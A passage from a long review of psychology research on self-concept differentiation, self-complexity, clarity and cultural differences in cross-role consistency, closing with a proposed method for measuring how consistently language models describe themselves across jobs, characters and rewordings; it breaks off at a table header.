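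Rivera and colleagues accept that mood and self-esteem affect authenticity ratings but deny that authenticity is the same thing as either. In one of their studies, authenticity correlated .28 with positive mood and .64 with self-esteem. The second correlation means that authenticity and self-esteem shared about 41 per cent of their variance, so a person could have one without the other. For example, she might feel that she lives in a way that is true to herself but have a low opinion of herself.

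They also cite studies in which authenticity predicted how well people coped with difficulties and how meaningful they found their lives, even with self-esteem held constant. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because self-esteem questionnaires aren't perfectly accurate. Suppose authenticity is correlated with meaning in life only because both are correlated with self-esteem, and the true correlations with self-esteem are .70 for authenticity and .60 for meaning. If the self-esteem questionnaire has a respectable reliability of .80, authenticity will still seem to predict meaning independently, with a weight of about .14. In a sample of a few hundred people, that could easily be statistically significant.

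Studies of morality provide better evidence that authenticity is more than feeling good. People who think about something moral they have done feel more authentic than people who think about something immoral, by more than the difference in their self-esteem would predict. Surveys by Cooper and colleagues support this. When they took happiness and self-esteem into account, acting extraverted no longer went with feeling authentic, but acting honestly, agreeably and conscientiously still did. If authenticity were only a matter of feeling good, it's hard to see why the link with extraversion would disappear while the others remained. "Honest" is close in meaning to "true to myself", which may account for some of the link with honesty, but that wouldn't explain the results for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

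The objection also applies to the strong link between authenticity and differentiation, since students who think well of themselves may both report feeling authentic and get low differentiation scores. Sheldon and colleagues' published correlations allow a rough check. In their first study, self-esteem correlated −.42 with differentiation and .48 with authenticity. If self-esteem were the only link between differentiation and authenticity, they would correlate at about −.20. The actual correlation was −.61, and holding self-esteem constant only weakens it to about −.51. In the second study, the same adjustment weakens the correlation from −.59 to about −.53.

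Overall self-esteem therefore explains little of why highly differentiated students feel less authentic. How they see themselves in particular roles might explain more. A student who likes herself overall but thinks she is a hopeless employee may rate herself unusually poorly in that role and also feel out of place at work. To check this, researchers would have to control for how favourably each student rated herself, on average, in each role, and use a differentiation score that doesn't depend on those averages.

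Rivera and colleagues think that feeling authentic could matter even if nobody has a true self. Many people believe that they should follow their true self to live a good life, so when they feel authentic, they conclude that they are living as they should. On this account, someone could be wrong about what they are really like and still benefit from feeling like themselves at work. People who don't believe that they should follow a true self, though, should gain less from feeling authentic.

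## Differentiation, self-complexity and self-concept clarity

People who know exactly how they change between roles can score high on differentiation, but so can people who have little idea what they are like in any role. Psychologists call this uncertainty low self-concept clarity, and it is more closely linked to poor adjustment than differentiation is. They also study self-complexity, which depends on how many separate sides people see to themselves. According to one influential theory, self-complexity protects people from stress.

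### Three invented women

Miriam is a nurse, a mother, a sister, a neighbour, a football coach, a friend and the treasurer of a choir, and she is calm, funny and well organized in all seven roles. Only two roles matter to Judith. She is forceful and precise as a barrister, and timid and forgetful with her parents. She could describe this difference without hesitating. Helen isn't sure what she is like at work or at home. She would call herself outgoing on Monday and shy on Thursday.

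Miriam would score low on differentiation and Judith high.

The psychologist Patricia Linville introduced self-complexity in the 1980s and defined it as "having more self-aspects and maintaining greater distinction among self-aspects". A self-aspect is often a role, but it can also be a relationship, an ability or a memory. Miriam has many self-aspects and Judith has few.

Self-concept clarity is the extent to which people's beliefs about themselves are clearly and confidently defined, consistent with one another and stable over time. Helen has little of it, but Judith can have plenty. Koch and Shepperd (2004) illustrate this in *Is Self-Complexity Linked to Better Coping?* with the example of a man who keeps his roles as father, friend, husband and employee separate but is certain how he sees himself in each.

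Helen's differentiation score is hard to predict. If her answers were nearly random, her ratings for the five usual roles would hardly correlate, and she would score among the most differentiated people in the sample on Donahue's index. Judith would also score among the most differentiated, although she and Helen have nothing else in common.

### Scoring self-complexity

Linville gave people 33 cards, each with an adjective such as "outgoing" or "lazy", and asked them to sort the cards into groups that described them, such as "home life". They could make as many groups as they liked, use a card more than once or leave it out. She scored the result with a statistic called *H*:

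*H = log₂ n − (sum of nᵢ × log₂ nᵢ) / n*

Here *n* is the number of cards, and each *nᵢ* is the number of cards that appear in a particular combination of groups. If someone makes two groups, "work" and "friends", a card can be in work only, friends only, both or neither. The table shows three ways of sorting eight cards.

| Sort | Work only | Friends only | Both | Neither | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
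| Same four cards in both groups | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Four cards in each group, none shared | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four cards in each group, two shared | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the top row, log₂ 8 is 3 and log₂ 4 is 2, so *H* is 3 − (4 × 2 + 4 × 2) / 8, or 1.

*H* is highest when the groups of traits are unrelated, so knowing that "funny" is in the work group gives no clue to whether it is also in the friends group. Someone who describes herself identically at work and with friends therefore gets the same score as someone who uses completely different words for the two. This makes *H* a poor measure of the distinctness in Linville's definition. In *Multiple Roles and Sense of Identity Among Women*, Pilarska (2016) lists several researchers who have questioned *H*, and she measures the number of roles and the overlap between them separately.

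*H* does depend on the number of groups. Judith can't score above 2 with two groups, but Miriam could score up to about 5 with seven. Miriam would score high if she put "patient" only under mother and "organized" only under treasurer because those qualities stand out in those roles. Leaving "patient" out of the treasurer group doesn't mean that she is impatient as treasurer, and on the role questionnaire she might rate herself 6 for "patient" in all seven roles. She can therefore be very complex and barely differentiated, while Judith is highly differentiated but low in complexity.

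### Does complexity protect people from stress?

Linville advised against putting all your eggs in one "cognitive basket". She assumed that a setback brings negative thoughts about the part of the self it concerns, and that these thoughts spread to closely connected parts. If Miriam's manager criticizes her, she may doubt herself as a nurse but still think well of herself as a mother and a coach. Someone who sees herself only as a nurse and a colleague, with much the same qualities in both roles, has no separate role in which she can still think well of herself.

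Linville's studies supported this. People low in self-complexity felt worse after a failure, and their moods varied more over two weeks. In 1987 she reported that people low in self-complexity had more depression and illness after stressful events than people high in it. Other researchers found that people high in self-complexity were less upset after a breakup if they kept their view of themselves as a partner separate from their other self-aspects.

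Many later results were less favourable. Koch and Shepperd describe a 2002 meta-analysis by Rafaeli-Mor and Steinberg, who found a small negative correlation, on average, between self-complexity and well-being. This doesn't refute Linville, because she never claimed that complex people are happier in general, only that stress harms them less. Testing her claim properly requires measuring people's complexity first and then seeing how well they cope with later stressful events. Rafaeli-Mor and Steinberg couldn't include most studies of that kind in their average, so they counted how many of the excluded studies supported the theory, and the count didn't favour it either.

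Koch and Shepperd still think complexity may help, and they attribute the mixed results to measurement. Linville's cards had about two positive adjectives for every negative one, so a high score mostly required making fine distinctions among one's good qualities. When other researchers scored positive and negative adjectives separately, depressed people tended to have more complex negative self-views, less complex positive ones, or both. In one study, negative complexity predicted who would still be depressed nine months later, even among people who started with similar levels of self-esteem and depression.

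This is a reasonable explanation of the conflicting results, but accepting it means giving up most of the original theory. Linville thought the structure of the self-concept mattered regardless of its content. If only positive complexity helps, the protection may come from having many positive beliefs about oneself.

Complexity may also have drawbacks. In an experiment by Halberstadt and colleagues, people who thought about their future selves in seven categories found it harder to make decisions about careers and hobbies, and were less satisfied with their decisions, than people who used three. Someone with a more complex self-concept may have to consider how a new job would affect her friendships and family as well as her work.

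### Differentiation and complexity in the same students

Lutz and Ross gave their 260 students both the role questionnaire and Linville's card sort, using the same 40 adjectives in each so that vocabulary couldn't explain any difference in results.

Students higher in self-complexity were less depressed (r = −.19), less lonely (−.25) and less prone to dissociation (−.26), and had higher self-esteem (.21), whereas those higher in self-concept differentiation fared worse on all four measures. Complexity and differentiation correlated at −.26. Differentiation was significantly related to how students remembered their parents, but complexity was not. Lutz and Ross suggest that fragmentation begins early in life, perhaps through neglect or trauma, while complexity develops later as people elaborate their view of themselves.

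Differentiation and complexity were not simply opposite ends of one scale, since each helped to predict loneliness after the other had been taken into account. Complexity explained only a further 2 per cent of the variation in loneliness. Lutz and Ross report a further 13 per cent for differentiation, but the correlations in the same article imply only about 8 per cent.

The differentiation part of this result agrees with most earlier research, but the self-complexity part does not seem dependable. According to Koch and Shepperd, Constantino and Pinel found no correlation between the two measures in 2000. In four studies published in 2003, Campbell, Assanand and Di Paula found no relation between self-complexity and adjustment.

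Campbell and colleagues divided measures of the self-concept into two groups, pluralism and unity. The pluralism measures were self-complexity and compartmentalization, which is how far people keep their good and bad qualities in separate self-aspects. The unity measures were differentiation, self-concept clarity, the average correlation between a person's self-aspects, and self-discrepancies, which are gaps between how people see themselves and how they would like to be or ought to be. The unity measures were moderately related to one another and to adjustment, while the pluralism measures were unrelated to each other, to the unity measures and to adjustment.

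Some of the agreement within the unity family comes from how the measures are constructed. Researchers can calculate differentiation from the average correlation between roles, as Sheldon and colleagues did, so two of the four measures are nearly the same. Self-discrepancies are also hard to separate from low self-esteem, since a person who falls far short of her ideal is unlikely to think well of herself. Still, complexity did not go with poor adjustment in any of the four studies, which suggests that having many self-aspects is not harmful in itself.

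Pilarska found something similar when she scored the components separately. She asked 152 Polish women, about half of them students and the rest mostly in their sixties, to name their roles and pick adjectives for each. The number of roles a woman named was only weakly related to how firm her sense of identity was (r = .10). Women who described their roles in more similar terms had a slightly firmer sense of identity (r = .21).

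The choice of roles may matter too. In Jordan and Cole's 1996 study of schoolchildren, the more "complex" children were more depressed, contrary to Linville's theory. But the researchers had supplied the roles and asked for ratings in each. Lutz and Ross point out that this made the measure of complexity closer to a measure of differentiation.

### Asking people how changeable they are

Another approach is to ask people directly how differently they see themselves behaving and feeling across situations and over time. McReynolds, Altrocchi and House (2000) did this in *Self-Pluralism*, using a scale of 30 yes-or-no items that isn't tied to a list of roles. Despite its name, the scale has little in common with what Campbell and colleagues call pluralism, because it doesn't count self-aspects.

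Judith and Helen could both score high on such a scale, Judith because she changes between court and her parents' house and Helen because she changes between Monday and Thursday. A low score is ambiguous as well. *Psychometric properties of the Polish version of the Self-Pluralism Scale (SPS)* mentions "pathological pseudounity", in which people claim to have a unified self because they suppress sides of themselves they would do better to integrate.

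### The self-concept clarity scale

Research on self-concept clarity grew out of the observation that people who score low on self-esteem questionnaires often seem unsure what they are like, rather than sure that they are bad. Jennifer Campbell tested this in several ways in 1990 (summarized in DeMarree and Bobrowski, 2017, *Structure and Validity of Self-Concept Clarity Measures*). People with low self-esteem were less certain of their trait ratings, and their ratings changed more over about two months. They were also more likely to contradict themselves by saying that both of two opposite traits described them, or that neither did.

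Campbell also found that their ratings were closer to the middle of the scale. Baird's criticism of Donahue's index depends on exactly this pattern.

In 1996 Campbell and colleagues published the questionnaire that most researchers now use. People rate their agreement with 12 statements, such as "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another", on a five-point scale. Agreeing with most of the statements lowers the score, but agreeing with a few, such as one about having a clear sense of who one is, raises it.

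In *The Divided Self Revisited*, Bigler, Neimeyer and Brown used differentiation and the clarity scale to predict eight outcomes in 133 students, including self-esteem, purpose in life, depression and anxiety. With differentiation entered first, clarity explained a further 9 to 33 per cent of the variation, depending on the outcome. Clarity was again the stronger correlate in 31 psychiatric inpatients, though in a sample that small a true correlation of .50 could easily appear as .20 or .70.

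The comparison favours clarity in one respect. On the clarity scale, as on the adjustment questionnaires, students agree or disagree with general statements about themselves, so a student who tends to describe herself negatively will do so on both. Differentiation is calculated by comparing hundreds of separate ratings, so that tendency affects the score less directly.

### Is low clarity just distress?

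Some of the wording in the clarity scale overlaps with distress. People score lower on clarity if they agree that they spend a lot of time wondering what kind of person they really are, or that they find it hard to make up their minds because they don't know what they want. Brooding and indecision are common in depression, so a depressed person might agree with both statements even if her view of herself had not changed.

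Clarity scores also change from day to day. Nezlek and Plesko (2001), in *Day-to-day relationships among self-concept clarity, self-esteem, daily events, and mood*, asked 103 people about their day twice a week for up to ten weeks. Their clarity varied with the day's good and bad events, their negative moods and their self-esteem. A quarrel may really make people less sure who they are, but it may also make them answer any question about themselves less favourably.

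The overlap with self-esteem is larger. DeMarree and Bobrowski reanalysed the correlations that Bigler and colleagues had published. Clarity correlated .64 with self-esteem, and depression was more closely related to self-esteem (−.73) than to clarity (−.63). When both were used to predict depression, self-esteem had a weight of −.54 and clarity had a weight of −.26. Going by those three correlations, clarity still explained some of the variation in depression beyond self-esteem, but only 4 or 5 per cent.

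They and their colleagues then collected data from another 347 people. The weight of the clarity scale in predicting depression fell from −.56 to −.15 once they included self-esteem. For perseverative thinking, or repeatedly going over the same thoughts, it fell only from −.66 to −.46. The larger remaining weight would make sense if some of the scale's statements describe brooding.

Controlling for self-esteem could remove part of the effect of low clarity, since being unsure of oneself may be one cause of low self-esteem. DeMarree and Bobrowski cite a long-term study by Wu, Watkins and Hattie that found effects in both directions, but stronger evidence that low self-esteem reduces clarity. *Self-Concept Clarity in Psychopathology* describes research in which low clarity accounted for part of the link between stressful events and depressed mood, even after controlling for self-esteem.

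Lewandowski and Nardone also found in 2012 that the self-descriptions of people with higher clarity scores agreed more closely with a friend's description of them. This finding doesn't rely on a mood questionnaire, and it would be odd if the clarity scale were only an indirect measure of unhappiness.

A more awkward problem is that the scale may not measure how clear people's self-concepts are. Among the same 347 people, clarity scores correlated only .19 with how certain people were of their trait ratings and .07 with how consistently they answered about opposite traits. Campbell and colleagues found somewhat higher correlations in 1996, about .3 with consistency and with stability over time. Single tasks like these are noisy, which lowers the correlations. But someone who feels she doesn't know herself may still describe herself quite consistently.

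### Having different selves or not knowing which is which

The evidence links poor adjustment more to not knowing who one is, or at least feeling that one doesn't know, than to seeing oneself differently in different roles. The number of self-aspects seems to have little to do with adjustment, differentiation is modestly related to it, and clarity is more strongly related. No one has shown that certainty about oneself makes differentiation harmless, so Judith may still have reason to worry.

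If certainty did so, the link between differentiation and distress should be weak among people with clear self-concepts and strong among people like Helen. Pilarska's 2017 article cites three studies that looked for this difference, including the one by Bigler and colleagues, and reports that none supported it. These tests need large samples. If 133 students were divided into a clear half and an unclear half, the difference between a correlation with distress of .35 in the unclear half and zero in the clear half would only just be statistically significant.

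Pilarska divided 544 Polish students by how they think rather than by how clear their self-concepts were. One group thought little about themselves or anything else. Another enjoyed thinking and had worked their experiences into a coherent picture. The remaining 201 students reflected on themselves a good deal but were less good at making sense of what they found. Higher differentiation went with a weaker sense of identity only among these 201. The students who thought least were the most differentiated, but within that group differentiation had no noticeable relation to identity.

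This fits the idea that seeing oneself differently across roles is a problem mainly for people who dwell on the differences and can't reconcile them, as Harter and Monsour believed was true of their ninth-graders. However, the evidence that the groups differed was only marginal for at least one outcome. The outcome was also a sense of identity rather than mood or self-esteem, and a questionnaire about feeling coherent and continuous over time partly overlaps with the clarity scale.

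The clarity scale is poorly suited to settling the matter because its statements concern the self in general. Judith might agree that her beliefs about herself conflict, since she believes she is both forceful and timid. She would lose points for clarity even though she knows exactly when each is true. Researchers could avoid this by asking people how certain they are of each rating in each role, and by repeating the questionnaire a month later. Judith would answer confidently and give much the same answers both times, while Helen would be unsure and her answers would change. Researchers could then test whether people like Judith are any more distressed than people like Miriam.

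## Stable patterns that differ by role, and the part played by culture

Someone can be very different in each of her roles and still be easy to predict. Ruth may be quiet at work and talkative with friends every week, while a colleague is loud in both places one week and silent in both the next. Within-role stability is how similarly a person describes herself in the same role on different occasions. In American research, people whose self-descriptions changed within the same relationship felt less authentic, whether their background was European or East Asian. People who described themselves differently across relationships also felt less authentic, but only if their background was European. Some of the harm attributed to differences between roles in the fragmentation view may therefore come from instability, or from living among people who disapprove of such differences.

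### If-then patterns

In the 1990s, the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that predictable differences of this kind are part of someone's personality rather than departures from it. They called them "if-then" patterns. For example, if Ruth is with friends, she talks, and if she is in a meeting, she listens.

Their best-known evidence comes from a summer camp, where they and Jack Wright studied how children responded to events such as teasing from another child or a warning from an adult. Some children were reliably aggressive when adults warned them but not when other children teased them, and others showed the opposite pattern. Two such children could be equally aggressive overall, but anyone looking after them would need to treat them differently.

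Shoda and colleagues compared each child's behavior with what was usual in the situation. Otherwise a child's pattern might have looked stable only because most children react more strongly to teasing than to praise. Role questionnaires need the same precaution. Sheldon and colleagues' students rated themselves, on average, as most conscientious in the employee role, so if Ruth always rates herself as more conscientious at work than with friends, the difference may reflect how most people see themselves at work more than anything distinctive about her.

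### Two people with the same difference between roles

Suppose Ruth and her colleague Daniel rate themselves on "talkative" once a month, from 1 to 7.

| Month | Ruth, with friends | Ruth, at work | Daniel, with friends | Daniel, at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| February | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| March | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| April | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Standard deviation over the months | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

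Ruth and Daniel both average 6 with friends and 2 at work, so their cross-role standard deviation, calculated from these averages, is the same (2.83). But Ruth is more talkative with friends than at work in every month, while Daniel is more talkative at work in March. His ratings within each role also vary more than twice as much as hers.

Most studies of self-concept differentiation use a single questionnaire, which can't separate the two. Daniel would look more differentiated than Ruth in January, when his gap is six points and hers is four, but less differentiated in March, when his is two and hers is six.

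Instability can make someone look differentiated who isn't. A woman might be equally talkative at work and with friends on average, but have ratings in each role that fluctuate as much as Daniel's and independently of each other. Her two ratings would still differ by about two points on a typical occasion. If unstable people are also unhappy, answers to a one-off questionnaire will show a link between differentiation and unhappiness even if lasting differences between roles are harmless.

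### Are these patterns common?

Researchers can check whether Ruth has a stable if-then pattern by asking her to rate how talkative she is in each of her five roles, asking again a few weeks later, and correlating the two sets of ratings. The correlation will be high if she rates herself as more talkative in the same roles both times.

Church and colleagues studied how people see themselves in different roles in *Self-concept consistency and short-term stability in eight cultures* (2012), with participants from the United States, Australia, Mexico, Venezuela, the Philippines, Malaysia, China and Japan. In every country, people described themselves fairly consistently across roles, but there were also reliable differences between roles. Over a short period, their self-ratings within each role were stable, and their if-then patterns (how their self-ratings varied from role to role) were moderately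 stable. Most of the differences between cultures involved Japan.

Baird's findings seem to conflict with this, because how much people's extraversion varied between roles in one week barely predicted how much it varied in another. But the size of the differences can change while the pattern stays the same. Ruth's gap between friends and work ranges from three to six points, but she is always more talkative with friends. Church and colleagues also relied on people's general impressions of themselves in each role, and a belief such as "I'm quiet at work" may be steadier than a week's behaviour.

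### Consistency in Korea and the United States

Researchers who compare cultures usually score how similar people's self-descriptions are across roles, which is roughly the reverse of differentiation. Locke and colleagues (2017) list several names for this similarity, including "cross-role consistency", "self-concept consistency" and "identity consistency".

Suh's doctoral dissertation, *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-Being* (1999), compared 123 Korean students with 84 American students. The Koreans described themselves less consistently across social roles, and their well-being depended less on how consistent they were. Suh also collected reports about the students from a friend and a family member. Consistent Americans were more likely than consistent Koreans to receive favourable feedback from others.

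His later article, *Culture, identity consistency, and subjective well-being* (2002), reports the same three differences between Koreans and North Americans. It also includes a study of individual differences, in which more consistent people knew themselves more clearly, were more assertive and were less affected by how others saw them.

The groups in the dissertation were too small to reliably detect any but large differences between correlations. If consistency correlated .45 with well-being among the Americans, for example, the Korean correlation would have to be about .20 or lower for the difference to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it. The cultural pattern in the 2013 meta-analysis makes it less likely that Suh's result was a fluke, though it doesn't show how large the difference is.

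Suh found a weaker version of the same pattern between American men and women. Because both groups speak the same language, problems translating the questionnaire can't explain it.

The reports from friends and relatives suggest why inconsistency might hurt Americans more. If people admire someone who is the same with everybody, an inconsistent person may lose their good opinion and feel worse. But the usual scoring could produce the same finding. An American student who is well liked may rate herself very favourably in every role, which would make her look consistent on Donahue's index. People would then seem to approve of her consistency when they were responding to her warmth or confidence. Suh's finding would be more convincing if it held among students who saw themselves equally favourably.

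### Differences between relationships and changes within them

In 2007, English and Chen compared how Asian Americans and European Americans described themselves in different situations. The two groups were about equally consistent across situations unless one of the situations involved their family. In a follow-up, the groups were equally stable over time within the same situation. English and Chen concluded that Asian Americans have self-concepts tailored to particular relationships, while European Americans see themselves in more general terms.

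*Self-concept consistency and culture* (2011) reports three studies on the consequences of an inconsistent self-concept. European Americans who described themselves more differently across relationships felt less authentic and had poorer relationships, but Asian Americans showed no such link. In both groups, people whose self-descriptions changed over time within the same relationship felt less authentic and had poorer relationships.

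A Chinese American student may be deferential to her father and bossy with her roommate. If this pattern holds month after month, these results give little reason to worry about her. If she is deferential to her father one month and defiant the next, she is more likely to feel false and to get on badly with him. The same is true of a student of European descent whose behavior toward her father changes in this way.

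However, conflict in a relationship might cause instability in how people see themselves, rather than result from it. A daughter who has just found out that her father read her letters will probably describe herself as less patient with him than she did a month earlier, and their relationship will be worse too. English and Chen measured authenticity and relationship quality as outcomes, so their findings may not extend to depression or anxiety.

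Zhu and colleagues' Chinese retirees don't fit this pattern, since those with more differentiated self-concepts reported poorer well-being. Instability might explain this if older adults' self-descriptions are less steady, as Diehl and colleagues found. Testing this would require surveying the retirees more than once.

An earlier study by Church and colleagues, published in 2008, also compared consistency and adjustment among students in the United States, Australia, Mexico, the Philippines, Malaysia and Japan. In all six countries, consistent people were better adjusted in some respects. The link was most dependable in the United States and weakest in Japan. Japanese students also described themselves less consistently than the others, but students in the other collectivistic countries did not show this pattern. Valuing the group over the individual is therefore probably not enough to explain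 why Japan differed.

### Why would culture matter?

East Asians' self-descriptions seem to vary more across roles, and that variation seems to be less closely related to their well-being. An explanation of one pattern may not explain the other.

People's families, friends and colleagues may expect different things of them, and varying to meet those expectations may do no harm. In a Canadian study, 220 undergraduates of European descent and 166 second-generation Asian Canadians described the traits they expressed with parents, siblings, friends and professors, and the traits that others wanted them to express. The Asian Canadians were less consistent than the European Canadians only between how they were with their parents and how they were with friends or siblings, and what others wanted from them differed in the same way.

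These students seem to change between home and their friends partly because their parents and friends want different things from them, as the specialization view predicts. But the students may have guessed what their parents wanted from their own usual behavior around them. Asking the parents directly would help check this.

In their eight-country study, Church and colleagues found that cultural tightness, or how strictly a society enforces its norms, did not account for the differences between countries. This counts only slightly against an explanation based on norms, because strict norms can require people to behave either consistently or differently across roles. One strict society might require a man to be as frank with his boss as with his brother, while another might require him to be frank with his brother and deferential to his boss.

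Another explanation is that East Asians find it easier to accept contradictions in themselves. Psychologists call this way of thinking dialecticism, and it includes the beliefs that two opposite things can both be true and that everything keeps changing. Joo and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that East Asians are more likely than Westerners to believe that traits and abilities can change, and suggest that East Asians may therefore view changing in a close relationship more favourably. Someone who thinks this way might notice that she is meek at home and bold with friends without concluding that one of the two is fake.

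In Church and colleagues' data, dialecticism partly explained the differences between countries, but how independent or interdependent people considered themselves did not. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* found in four studies that dialecticism also helped explain why people who felt that their two cultures fitted together described themselves more consistently. The researchers expected this to apply to people of various backgrounds, including those whose heritage culture isn't dialectical. Accepting contradictions in oneself may come partly from having to manage two cultures, rather than from growing up with a particular philosophy.

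This evidence is somewhat circular, because questionnaires on dialectical beliefs about oneself tend to include questions about whether people change depending on whom they are with. Anyone who says they do will probably also rate themselves differently in different roles. A general tolerance of contradiction should make people less consistent across all their roles, but the Asian Americans and Asian Canadians differed from their classmates mainly where family was involved, a pattern that norms explain better.

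People from different cultures may also use rating scales differently. Researchers have found that East Asians choose the midpoint of a scale more often than European Americans do, and more often when answering in their own language than in English. Since midpoint ratings raise scores on Donahue's index, this habit could make Koreans look less consistent than Americans. It could also weaken the link between consistency and well-being in Korea, as a habit of modesty might.

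A preference for the midpoint should affect comparisons between any two roles, so it doesn't readily explain why the North American groups differed mainly in comparisons involving parents or other relatives. This preference is harder to rule out in comparisons between countries, where people usually answer in different languages. Of the three explanations, norms best account for the North American results, while dialecticism has some support as an explanation of why Japan stands out.

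### Can accepted differences still have a cost?

People who act differently with each person may be harder to know, even where nobody disapproves of the inconsistency. Choi and Oishi (2024) cite earlier research in which Asians felt less understood by others than Americans did, and this gap accounted for the difference in average life satisfaction between the two groups. They propose that inconsistency is one reason East Asians perceive less responsiveness (understanding, validation and care) from others. For example, a mother who sees only her son's dutiful side may not realize that he needs cheering up.

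If inconsistency makes people feel misunderstood and therefore less satisfied, Koreans who are more inconsistent should be less satisfied than other Koreans. Suh found that Koreans' well-being depended less on consistency than Americans' did, so any such effect is probably small or offset by the benefits of fitting in. The average gap between the two cultures could also have other causes, such as different ideas about how much of oneself to reveal.

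### What this means for the fragmentation view

The fragmentation view is more plausible in a narrower form, in which people suffer when their selves clash, shift unpredictably or fail to fit together. The evidence makes it hard to defend the broader claim that differences between roles are harmful in themselves for everyone.

Du and Kato report two studies of their own that support the narrower version. In 2017, they used a questionnaire on whether people think of actions in terms of purpose or mechanics, such as seeing locking a door as securing the house or as turning a key. They reasoned that people who think in terms of purpose can see their different roles as parts of a whole. Higher differentiation went with higher subjective well-being among these people, but with lower well-being among those who thought in terms of mechanics.

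They found the same reversal in 2018 when they measured more directly how well people's role-selves were organized. Both studies used the corrected standard deviation, so the results aren't simply due to the scoring problem that Baird identified. The results also suggest another explanation for Baird's near-zero correlations. If differentiation helps some people and hurts others, a sample containing both could show no link overall.

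Their 2018 measure of organization combines how similar a person's role-selves are with how much they affect one another and work together. Similarity is close to the opposite of differentiation, so the measure partly reflects differentiation, which it is supposed to be separate from. The 2017 measure avoids this problem, but thinking about purposes is only an indirect sign that someone has an organized view of herself.

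The effect may also depend on what differs between roles. Du and Kato describe a 2013 study by Dunlop, Walker and Wiens, who applied the corrected score to people's traits, their goals and the stories they told about themselves. Differences in traits across roles were not significantly related to adjustment (r = −.11). People whose goals differed more were better adjusted (r = .25), while those whose stories differed more were worse adjusted (r = −.23). Someone who wants a promotion at work and a quiet evening at home may benefit from pursuing both. She may find it harder to be content if the story she tells about her life at work has little to do with the one she tells about her life at home.

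## How consistently language models describe themselves across roles

A language model may describe itself differently when it does a different job, such as tutoring, writing code or keeping a lonely user company. It may also do so when a user tells it to play a character or when someone rewords the question. Only the change of job resembles a person's change of role, but most of the research concerns the other two. Researchers have shown that models readily take on the traits of an assigned character, and that their answers shift with the wording or order of a questionnaire. This work doesn't establish whether an assistant sees itself differently as a tutor than as a companion.

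### Jobs, characters and rewordings

Developers train a chatbot to be the same assistant whatever users ask of it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes this assistant as a privileged persona with stable values and traits, rather than one passing role among many. Its character is supposed to stay the same when it explains fractions to a child and then repairs a programmer's code, even though people's expectations change. The same is true of Ruth when she leaves the office to meet her friends. If the assistant rates itself as more patient when tutoring and blunter when reviewing code, the difference is comparable to the one between Ruth's self-ratings at work and with friends.

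Self-ratings given while playing a character are different, because they describe the character. If Ruth joined a theatre group and filled in the questionnaire as Lady Macbeth, her rating for "ruthless" would show only how well she knew the play. Likewise, a model that is told to play a gloomy poet and rates itself as gloomy is following its instructions. Counting the gap between the poet's ratings and the default assistant's as differentiation would give the highest scores to the models that follow such instructions most closely.

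Models can follow an assigned role quite literally. In an experiment from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that it was a researcher who "systematically gathers, evaluates, and synthesizes information", and asked who it was. It replied that it was a researcher and repeated the description almost word for word. It then denied having personal experiences, emotions or opinions, which sounds more like the default assistant than a researcher.

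Rewording a question is the simplest of the three. Ruth should give much the same answer whether a psychologist asks if she is "talkative" at work or if she "talks a lot" there. If a model answers two such questions differently, the cause is measurement error or poor stability within the role, since the role hasn't changed.

In practice, jobs and characters overlap. Companies usually set up a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which found instructions about role or identity in over 90 per cent of them. The analysis also examined 41 prompts closely and found that they covered communication style and control of the model's behaviour as well as identity.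 If a company writes "You are a patient maths tutor" and the model rates itself 7 for "patient", the model is following instructions, even though tutoring is a normal job for an assistant. A higher rating for "playful", which the prompt doesn't mention, would be more informative.

A model also has less to draw on than Ruth, who can think back over years of meetings. In a new conversation, it usually has no record of its earlier tutoring, so it may describe what people expect of a tutor, as Baird suspected people do when they can't remember a role well. Asking the model after a real tutoring session would at least give it some of its own behaviour to describe.

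### A way to measure it

A study of an assistant's jobs could go like this:

1. Choose a trait list, such as 60 adjectives, with as many unflattering ones as flattering ones.
2. Write a short task for each role, such as explaining fractions, repairing a program or chatting with someone who can't sleep. Leave out any instruction about personality.
3. After the task, ask the model to rate itself on one adjective from 1 to 7. Use a fresh copy of the conversation for each adjective, and go through the whole list many times in each role.
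4. Change the wording of the question and the order of the answer options from one run through the list to the next.
5. Correlate the trait profiles from different runs, keeping pairs from the same role separate from pairs from different roles.

Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had language models rate themselves, but not in different roles. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, they asked 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 between each of 464 pairs of opposites, such as "uninspiring" and "charismatic". They requested each rating separately so that it couldn't influence the next, and told the models to describe their usual behaviour rather than an ideal.

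Researchers can ask a language model to describe itself in each role in a separate conversation, with no memory of its earlier answers. They can't do this with people, who remember their earlier answers and may react to them.

The rewordings also need to be chosen carefully. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ten versions of a questionnaire instruction, including "Adopt a consistent persona and answer in line with that persona throughout." In a study of differentiation, that instruction would tell the model to play a character instead of describing the assistant, and to show the consistency that the study is trying to measure.

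### Separating role differences from noise

Models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question may get a rating of 5 one time and 6 the next. This noise lowers the correlation between any two profiles, which raises the differentiation score.

Suppose a developer tests an assistant as a tutor and as a coder. Its self-descriptions correlate at .80 between two runs in the same role and at .60 between runs in different roles. The usual formula gives a differentiation of 1 − .60, or .40. But with this much noise between runs, even an assistant whose self-description did not depend on its role would reach a correlation of only .80, not 1.

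The standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the noise allows:

*corrected correlation = correlation between roles / √(reliability in role A × reliability in role B)*

Reliability here is the correlation between two runs in the same role. Both roles have a reliability of .80, so the corrected correlation between them is .60 / .80 = .75, and differentiation is 1 − .75 = .25. Subtracting the gap between runs in the same role (.20) from the raw score (.40) would give .20, which is too low because noise also shrinks the real difference between the roles.

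Here is the same assistant with two others, all three of them invented:

| Assistant | Same role | Different roles | Raw differentiation | Corrected differentiation |
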